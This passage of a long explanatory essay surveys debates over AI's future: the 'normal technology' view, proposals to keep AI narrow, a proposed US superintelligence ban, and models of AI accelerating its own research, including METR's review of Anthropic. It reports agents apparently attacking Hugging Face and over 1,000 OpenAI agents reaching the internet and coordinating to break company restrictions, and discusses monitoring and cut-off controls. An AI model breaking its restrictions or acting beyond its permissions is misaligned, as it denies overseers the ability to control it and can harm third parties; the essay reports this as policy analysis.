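Technology does explain why people are more powerful than they used to be, but the argument from our ancestors also leaves out that people had to use their intelligence to invent it, which took thousands of years. An AI that could invent much faster might gain power in the same way. It would still need people to build and use its inventions, at least at first, so the dispute is again about diffusion.

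### People as supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gradually take over the execution of tasks, while people decide what it should do and check the results. They predict that this work of directing and checking AI will make up a growing share of all work. Specifying exactly what one wants is hard, as anyone who has outsourced a software project knows. They also expect companies to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Engineers can help people keep control by monitoring systems, fitting automatic cut-offs, restricting each system to the access it needs and using simpler AIs to monitor more complex ones.

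Radiology is an early sign that a job can survive when AI gets good at its central task. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better within five years. Ethan Zuckerman reports in Prospect magazine that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and doesn't attribute the growth to any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

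Commercial incentives to keep AI under control look less reliable at the companies that build it than at those that buy it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an experiment. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) blames OpenAI for removing restrictions and containing the agents poorly because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. A hospital that buys AI has strong reasons to avoid such risks, but a developer racing its competitors may decide to take them.

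### What the view predicts

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up misunderstandings. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025 but declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think the future depends heavily on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. They argued that the effects of AI will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against their view. They did not predict that AI would stop improving, and they cautioned that readers who had warmed to their earlier essay after OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it.

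They consider the social effects of AI harder to predict than its technical progress. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage. AI manipulation of elections had not materialised, though many had thought it imminent. They therefore favour resilience, meaning institutions that can adapt to unforeseen shocks. They oppose drastic measures to contain a superintelligence because these would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and make society more fragile.

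Many people have looked for a middle ground between the essay and *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard to find, because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, and combining them may produce contradictions. Recursive self-improvement is central to *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in the essay because they believe that an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. If their view is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong, and they admit in a footnote that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

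The two views may be easier to combine than they seem, since AI could improve quickly but still spread slowly. Combining them means dropping the essay's doubt that AI can far surpass people, but its account of the four stages doesn't depend on that doubt.

### Other sceptics and the results of 2026

Newport, a computer scientist, makes a more technical objection. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that if it is, developers are still "many, many key technical innovations away". In his view, making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a rhetorical crutch that lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with the technical details.

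Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective systems that include people and their environment. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks separating AI from people makes it both dangerous and unproductive. His view fits with the idea that people and their tools should count as one unit. His argument is a reason to design AI for collaboration, but it doesn't show that an AI working alone would be weak.

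Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, says they should now drop several arguments. These include the claims that AI is only a fancy autocomplete, that deep learning, its main method, is about to stop improving, and that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on any of these, but the events of 2026 have weakened some of their own arguments.

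Their doubts about programming have held up worst. In 2025 they wrote that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems but that its effect on real software engineering appeared modest. A year later, oliviahelens reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 90 per cent of its own code. The guide also described the field as nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Yet by METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Williams cites, AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration in the company's progress, although this is not yet a runaway loop.

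The year's mathematical proofs suggest that more tasks resemble chess than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, so they did not simply lack time to calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds, but perhaps not for long. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20 per cent behind superforecasters. It extrapolated that they would draw level by mid-2027. The prediction about persuasion is harder to check because few ethical experiments could test whether AI can persuade people to harm themselves.

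Newport's claim about missing ideas has held up better. A proof doesn't show that a model can keep learning on the job, and many researchers share his doubt that today's approach is enough. But he doesn't name the missing innovations, so it's hard to tell whether developers are getting closer to them. The argument about diffusion has weakened the least, because the year's most impressive results came from laboratories, and most firms still don't use AI.

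### The critics' replies

One reply to the argument about diffusion is that AI might speed up its own adoption. Newman points out that people had to reorganise work around earlier technologies, whereas a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the work. He adds that cautious firms may have to adopt AI too, because start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt it quickly and outcompete everyone else.

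The history of electricity offers a partial test of this reply. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free, so not knowing how to use them was no longer much of an obstacle. Devine found that power companies still had less success with firms that already generated their own electricity than with firms building new plants. If AI follows this pattern, expert help from AI will speed adoption mostly through new firms, and adoption will be slow in fields such as health care and law, where a newcomer needs a licence.

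Another reply is that electricity is the wrong comparison. oliviahelens argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their own plans, while AI can do some of the thinking and act on a brief instruction. An electric motor could not suggest a better factory layout or order the parts. Past predictions of a complete break were wrong, but concluding from this that AI must be like earlier technologies would rule out such a break ever happening. She concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it.

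This is close to Williams's view that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of change but not its direction. Since none of these arguments is conclusive, he wants governments and the public to give serious weight to the possibility that the fast view is right. Narayanan and Kapoor partly fit his description. They don't expect progress to stop at the world they describe, and they compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could not have predicted electricity or computers. But they dispute the direction when they deny that AI could greatly surpass people who use it, and results in mathematics from 2026 have weakened that part of their case most.

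## Keeping AI narrow by choice

Both sides of this dispute mainly try to predict the path of AI, but in a third view that path is partly a decision about what to build. General AI and superintelligence are goals that particular companies have chosen, so the companies could aim for something else, or governments could require them to. Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI to remain a tool, but they expect this to happen mainly because of commercial incentives.

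A tool AI gives answers or advice for a person to act on, while an agent acts on its own. In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds the best route but leaves the driving to the user. Such a tool could still be general, so keeping AI a tool is a different policy from keeping it narrow.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a world that has extremely capable AI but doesn't need a general agent. The basic unit of AI in this world is the service. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service takes a document, returns it in another language and stops, whereas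 a general agent would pursue open-ended goals for as long as it ran.

In this model, generality belongs to the whole collection of services. A customer who wants a bridge could combine services for surveying, structural design and costing. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can grow to cover tasks that nobody planned for. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". In a talk published by Effective Altruism (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" has the same role in this term as "general" has in AGI. The model still includes agents, but as products for particular jobs.

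Drexler's scenario differs from the incremental trajectory because he expects AI to automate more and more of AI research, which would accelerate progress. The improvement would take place across many research tools rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself, and people could guide and monitor it from outside without slowing it down. He argues that by the time anyone could easily build a self-modifying agent, AI services would already do whatever a customer might want from such an agent.

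Drexler offers the model as both a description and a recommendation, but the description has held up only in part. Companies do build products from many components, but they now use a few general language models for much of the work, whereas he expected diverse services to need diverse systems. He also does not claim that the recommended path is safe. Services could help criminals, produce addictive products and make it easier to build a dangerous general agent. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, also worries about misuse and about whether anyone can ensure that such systems work towards broadly beneficial outcomes.

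### What each proposal would limit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. People have all three, so a machine with all three could replace them. A machine with only one or two is more likely to remain a tool. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, and give safe harbours to systems that are demonstrably narrow, passive or weak. He would also cap the computation used to train any model at 10^27 operations and limit how fast models run.

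Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would limit only an AI's autonomy. Its knowledge could still cover every field, and it could be far more capable than any person. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty as probabilities, and neither has goals of its own. Researchers could use a Scientist AI to speed up science, or to estimate the chance that another system's planned action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high.

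Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in a November 2025 essay. He wants systems that stay within set limits, serve people and mostly focus on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. His proposal would limit the systems' autonomy and, less strictly, their generality, but not their capability within the chosen field. A system that diagnosed disease better than every doctor but could do nothing else would be narrow AI, even if it were called superintelligence.

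| Proposal | Generality | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Limits each service, but not the collection | Limits each service's task, time and resources | No limit |
| Aguirre | Limits it when autonomy and capability are both high | Limits it when generality and capability are both high | Limits it in the same way, and caps computation |
| Bengio | No limit | Rules out goals and independent action | No limit |
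| Suleyman | Favours one field at a time | Sets firm limits | No limit within the field |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A law needs more precise definitions than an essay, especially if violators can go to prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

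The bill's sponsors had trouble settling on a definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released three weeks before the bill, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have included general AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is closer to superintelligence but still a lower bar, since a system can beat people at most tasks without being far better than the best people. The ban also covers any system, however narrow, that could work out how to wipe out humanity or take away its power, and then do so.

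Developers of "advanced" AI would also have to stop work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap.

The most disputed part is a separate ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions.

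Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill covers systems already in use. The sponsors' own press release said today's models can hack into computers, another trait the bill lists, and automate research that produces smarter AI. The bill does not define recursive self-improvement, and its criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

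The criticism is largely right about the wording. Depending on how courts read "deceive", the ban might cover even a poker program, because it wins by bluffing. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The sponsors could defend the broad wording by saying they mean to cover today's most powerful models, since they think companies are already losing control of them. But a ban triggered by any one trait protects useful narrow systems poorly, because a system can have one dangerous ability without being general or autonomous. Aguirre's test avoids this problem by requiring three properties at once, though it might allow a narrow system that is very good at designing weapons.

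Other critics accept some of the bill's aims. In his response to the announcement, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported an AI agency and allowed that a pause of some years might be needed, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country. According to a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026), Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have called for a prohibition that could end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

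An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require tests of powerful systems before Congress decided what to forbid. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says the bill's main concern is systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains and potentially modify themselves to escape control. The bill's text on Congress.wiki provides for reports on the risks found and recommendations for containing them. Testing would give regulators evidence about which systems to forbid, but it would not stop a company from building one in the meantime.

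### Whether narrow tools would be enough

The case for stopping short of general autonomous systems has three premises: narrow tools can provide most of AI's benefits, regulators can define narrowness and check for it, and governments can make developers comply. Restraint gives up too many of those benefits if the first premise is false, and it won't last if either of the others is.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that narrow systems can be enough, at least where a science has plentiful data and a well-defined problem. The achievements of 2026 favor general systems instead. General models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reports, and rewrote large bodies of software, without anyone having to build a separate system for each job.

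However, those achievements are a better argument for generality than for autonomy. A mathematician can check a proof before publishing it, and a software company can inspect new code before running it, so neither needs an AI that is free to act in the world. Giving up autonomy would probably sacrifice much less than giving up generality. The losses would be greatest where people can't react fast enough, as in defending a computer network against an automated attack.

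### Whether anyone can check

It used to be easy to see that an AI system was narrow, because a chess program contained little except chess. A language model learns from text on nearly every subject, and the same model can translate, write software or plan a journey. Drexler argues that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task. A good translator has to know about medicine to translate a medical paper, but a translation service can still be limited to translating. This is a sound point about how a system is used, but it is less help to an inspector who needs to know what the system could do if someone changed its instructions.

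Computation is easier to measure, but it is a poor measure of generality or autonomy, and any fixed limit becomes outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take only 10^25 just over four years from now. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which would gradually restrict smaller companies and universities too.

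Connecting systems makes the checks even harder. Suppose a drug company has ten narrow systems. One identifies proteins involved in a disease and another predicts their shapes. Others propose molecules, estimate how strongly they bind, predict their toxicity, predict how the body absorbs them, plan their manufacture, run a laboratory robot, analyse the results and design a clinical trial. The company then adds a planning program to coordinate them.

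| What the planner can do | Autonomy of the whole | Generality of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Pass results along in a fixed order, with a chemist approving each step | Low | One field |
| Choose experiments and run them within a budget | Considerable | One field |
| Also write software, train new systems and buy outside services | High | No fixed limit |

When its parts run in a fixed order, the combined system can start with a disease and end with a candidate drug, which no part can do alone. It is still narrow because it can do nothing else. Letting the planner choose and run experiments makes the system an agent, but only for drug discovery.

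The combined system starts to become general when its planner can acquire abilities that the ten systems lack. If asked to audit a bank, for example, the planner could train or hire what it needed. The combined system would count as general AI only once it could do most intellectual work this way. It might never get that far, because many fields lack the data or quick tests needed to train a new system. But once the planner can add any abilities, inspecting the ten original systems would no longer reveal everything the combined system could do, so the regulator would need to inspect the planner and its permissions.

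The company would probably use a language model as the planner. That model could attempt the audit without any new components, so only instructions and permissions would keep the system narrow, and an employee might change those in an afternoon.

The proposals would stop this project at different points. Aguirre's three-property test would probably allow the planner to run experiments but not to extend itself into any field. Bengio's approach would let a Scientist AI predict what each experiment would show and leave the choice to a chemist. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might apply before the company connected anything. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe making their drug-design software reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly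 toxic, including the nerve agent VX. A court could well decide that such software helps to design chemical weapons.

### Whether developers would comply

Developers would face pressure to break even a clear rule. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives two reasons why tools tend to become agents. First, a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, so a business that lets its AI act will be faster and cheaper than one that doesn't. Second, agents can become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, calculations and experiments will learn more than one that only receives what people give it. Developers therefore have a reason to put agents inside their tools, even if customers want only answers.

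In 2016 a DeepMind system recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and the operators decided whether to use them. DeepMind reported in 2018 that the operators had found this took too much effort, so the system now controlled the cooling directly, within safety limits, and operators could take over. The tool had become an agent, as Branwen would expect, but it remained narrow.

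This outcome also fits Drexler's reply that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. Managers may let AI make thousands of quick tactical choices, but they usually have time to choose between strategies it has prepared. But many tactical choices can add up to a strategy. For example, if AI chooses every experiment in a laboratory, it largely determines what the laboratory will discover.

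Voluntary promises have done little to restrain AI companies so far. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The press release is advocacy, but if its account is accurate, a company can fail to enforce limits on autonomy even when it wants to.

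Governments also face competitive pressure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which predicts that the first country to automate AI research could turn a small lead into an insurmountable one, and then into military superiority. President Trump expressed a similar belief in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this will be reluctant to stop alone. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Act would direct the government to seek such an agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill also seeks a ban.

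The dominance doctrine assumes that the winner could control its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", which has similar expectations about the technology but predicts that nobody would stay in control. On that view, no country would gain by winning, and each has a selfish reason to stop if it can verify that its rivals have stopped too. Inspectors could look for large data centres and count chips, which would help to enforce a limit on computation. A limit on autonomy would be much harder to enforce, because a government could give a permitted tool the power to act once the inspectors had left.

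## Whether AI research speeds itself up

A government that expects whichever country automates AI research first to gain a permanent lead is assuming recursive self-improvement, as is a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. But AI can greatly help AI researchers without causing one. Discoveries usually get harder as the easy ones run out, so an explosion requires each improvement in AI to add research capacity faster than the next one uses it up.

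### A model of the loop

A simple model reduces the question to one number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But each doubling also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

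| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | About 3 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | About 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Taken literally, the model with r = 1.2 gives infinitely efficient software after about four and a half years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, and the model can't predict when.

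An r below 1 rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but companies also buy more chips, and AI could still improve very quickly for as long as investors kept paying for them. If r is 0.7 and the number of chips doubles every year, software efficiency in this model settles at about 2.3 doublings a year.

### Estimating r

In principle, r is easy to estimate from the past. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. Research effort is much harder to measure, because it combines people's work with the computing power they use for experiments.

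Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research output depends on labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Kwa also estimates that computing power triples each year. If the research workforce doubled every year, these figures would make r about 1.25. If it grew by half, r would be about 1.5, and if it tripled, r would be 1. So a plausible change in workforce growth, which is poorly measured, determines whether r is well above the level at which the loop sustains itself or only just reaches it. The calculation also relies on a period when people did most of the research, and r could be different once AI does it.

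Sceptics think the loop is far weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable to r, r is between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist known for predicting the fall in the price of solar power, still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

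The blog's owner, the economist Noah Smith, describes another estimate in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the model above, ideas get harder to find even when r is 1.2, since each doubling takes 1.78 times the effort of the one before. An explosion only requires the supply of AI researchers to grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

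With estimates between 0.1 and 1.5, nobody knows r well enough to use it for a forecast.

### Steps that AI does not speed up

The model assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, their share limits the overall pace. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part takes 0.8 days, but the other 20 days remain, so the project takes 20.8 days and the speedup is about 4.8. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which limits the speedup to 5.

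| Share of the work done 100 times faster | Overall speedup | Limit, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

Both sides can find support in this table. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace, so a company could automate a great deal and speed up its research only a little. But going from 95 to 99 per cent triples the pace, so if automation gets that far, the last few steps could speed up research abruptly.

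The formula underestimates the speedup if researchers can change how they work. Kwa argues this from a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, they must have replaced some of their other work with code, perhaps by trying things out instead of thinking them through.

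Kwa uses a standard economic formula that allows for this, and calculates that eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). He lowers the estimate to roughly 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code than people do and some of the code is barely useful. Researchers may also write more code simply because coding with AI is fun. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

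### Computing power for experiments

The most disputed bottleneck is the computing power needed to test ideas. An AI might propose a hundred changes to a training method in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work requires training models, and a company has a limited number of chips.

In Greenblatt's formula, if the computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 1.22 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. The loop would accelerate only if r were above about 1.8. So someone fairly optimistic about r could expect either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much research relies on experiments.

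The constraint is probably looser than this. More efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips, at least when a small model is enough for the test. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. Computing power isn't fixed in practice, either. By Kwa's figures, tripling it every year multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually, even if researchers get no faster.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), where he explains why he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In passages that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research is much like mathematics, in which AI has suddenly become superhuman. Both, he says, reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and both produce answers that someone can check. The comparison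 works well for small experiments but is weaker for ideas that can only be tested in a very large model, because a computer can check a proof cheaply, while a full training run is one of the most expensive things a company does.

The more AI research depends on computing power, the more AI must be speeding up researchers to explain a given acceleration in progress. Cotra works this out for a company whose AI has doubled its overall pace of progress, which comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If only algorithmic progress has accelerated, it must be two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally to that progress, researchers must then be working four to nine times as fast.

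Cotra thinks researchers may now have to work about ten times faster to double the pace of AI progress, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Every researcher would have to do ten days' work each day, which is much harder to achieve than giving each of them ten assistants. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Anyone who doesn't believe a speedup this large has to think either that experiments matter less than Cotra assumes or that AI hasn't doubled the pace of progress.

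### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace comes from METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

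METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled for well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

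When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison with rivals misleading.

The answer also depends heavily on models that outsiders can't examine. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He notes that Anthropic's public models alone could support that view.

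METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It did not find that AI was improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

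Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r or settle the dispute about experiments. METR reported no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

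METR disclosed other weaknesses. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future.

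*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Investors like fast progress, but the company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. An estimate just under two is therefore convenient for Anthropic, because it suggests fast progress without reaching the threshold.

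In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

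### How 1.9 becomes 1.7

The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster combines METR's figure for the pace, 1.9 times the old one, with its guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase. The increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Multiplying the effects of the causes instead of adding them, and starting from METR's rounder figure of 2, gives 2^0.8, which is also about 1.7.

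The result is only as good as the two numbers behind it. The table uses the additive method.

| Current pace compared with the earlier one | Pace due to AI alone, if it caused 80% of the increase | Pace due to AI alone, if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 (high, but METR would not be surprised) | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The lower figures would have been much less surprising, since Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A forecaster who trusted the all-developer figure would have little reason to predict superintelligence much sooner than before.

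Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to work about 2.6 times as fast to achieve that speedup without more computing power.

### What the acceleration means

Naam argued in his September essay, before METR's assessment, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That now looks wrong for Anthropic, unless METR's lowest figures are correct. His other arguments have held up better. He says that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and that companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. He also cites OpenAI data showing that AI automates only short pieces of the research process.

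AI can speed up research even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that AI tools make researchers three times as productive and then stop improving. Progress jumps, but the researchers also reach the harder problems sooner, and the pace drifts back towards its old rate. Cotra accepts this mechanism and points out that AI has to speed researchers up by more and more just to hold the new pace, which she expects it to do. Naam expects diminishing returns to outweigh the speedup from AI. METR's assessment can't show who is right, because it measured about a year of faster progress, which both accounts allow for.

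In March, Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) took a similar position to Naam's. Lambert thought that coding assistants were removing serious obstacles to training larger models and would help bring at least a year of rapid progress, but that this would not lead to a fast takeoff.

Smith was agnostic when he introduced Naam's essay, but by November he doubted that AI safety debates should revolve around an intelligence explosion. He had written in September that AI is improving so quickly that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. He is probably right that many of the same dangers would arrive either way. But a government that had until 2040 could test systems, pass laws and correct its mistakes, and it could do very little of that by next year.

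The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds. In November Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either figure warranted serious planning.

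### Measurements that would separate the readings

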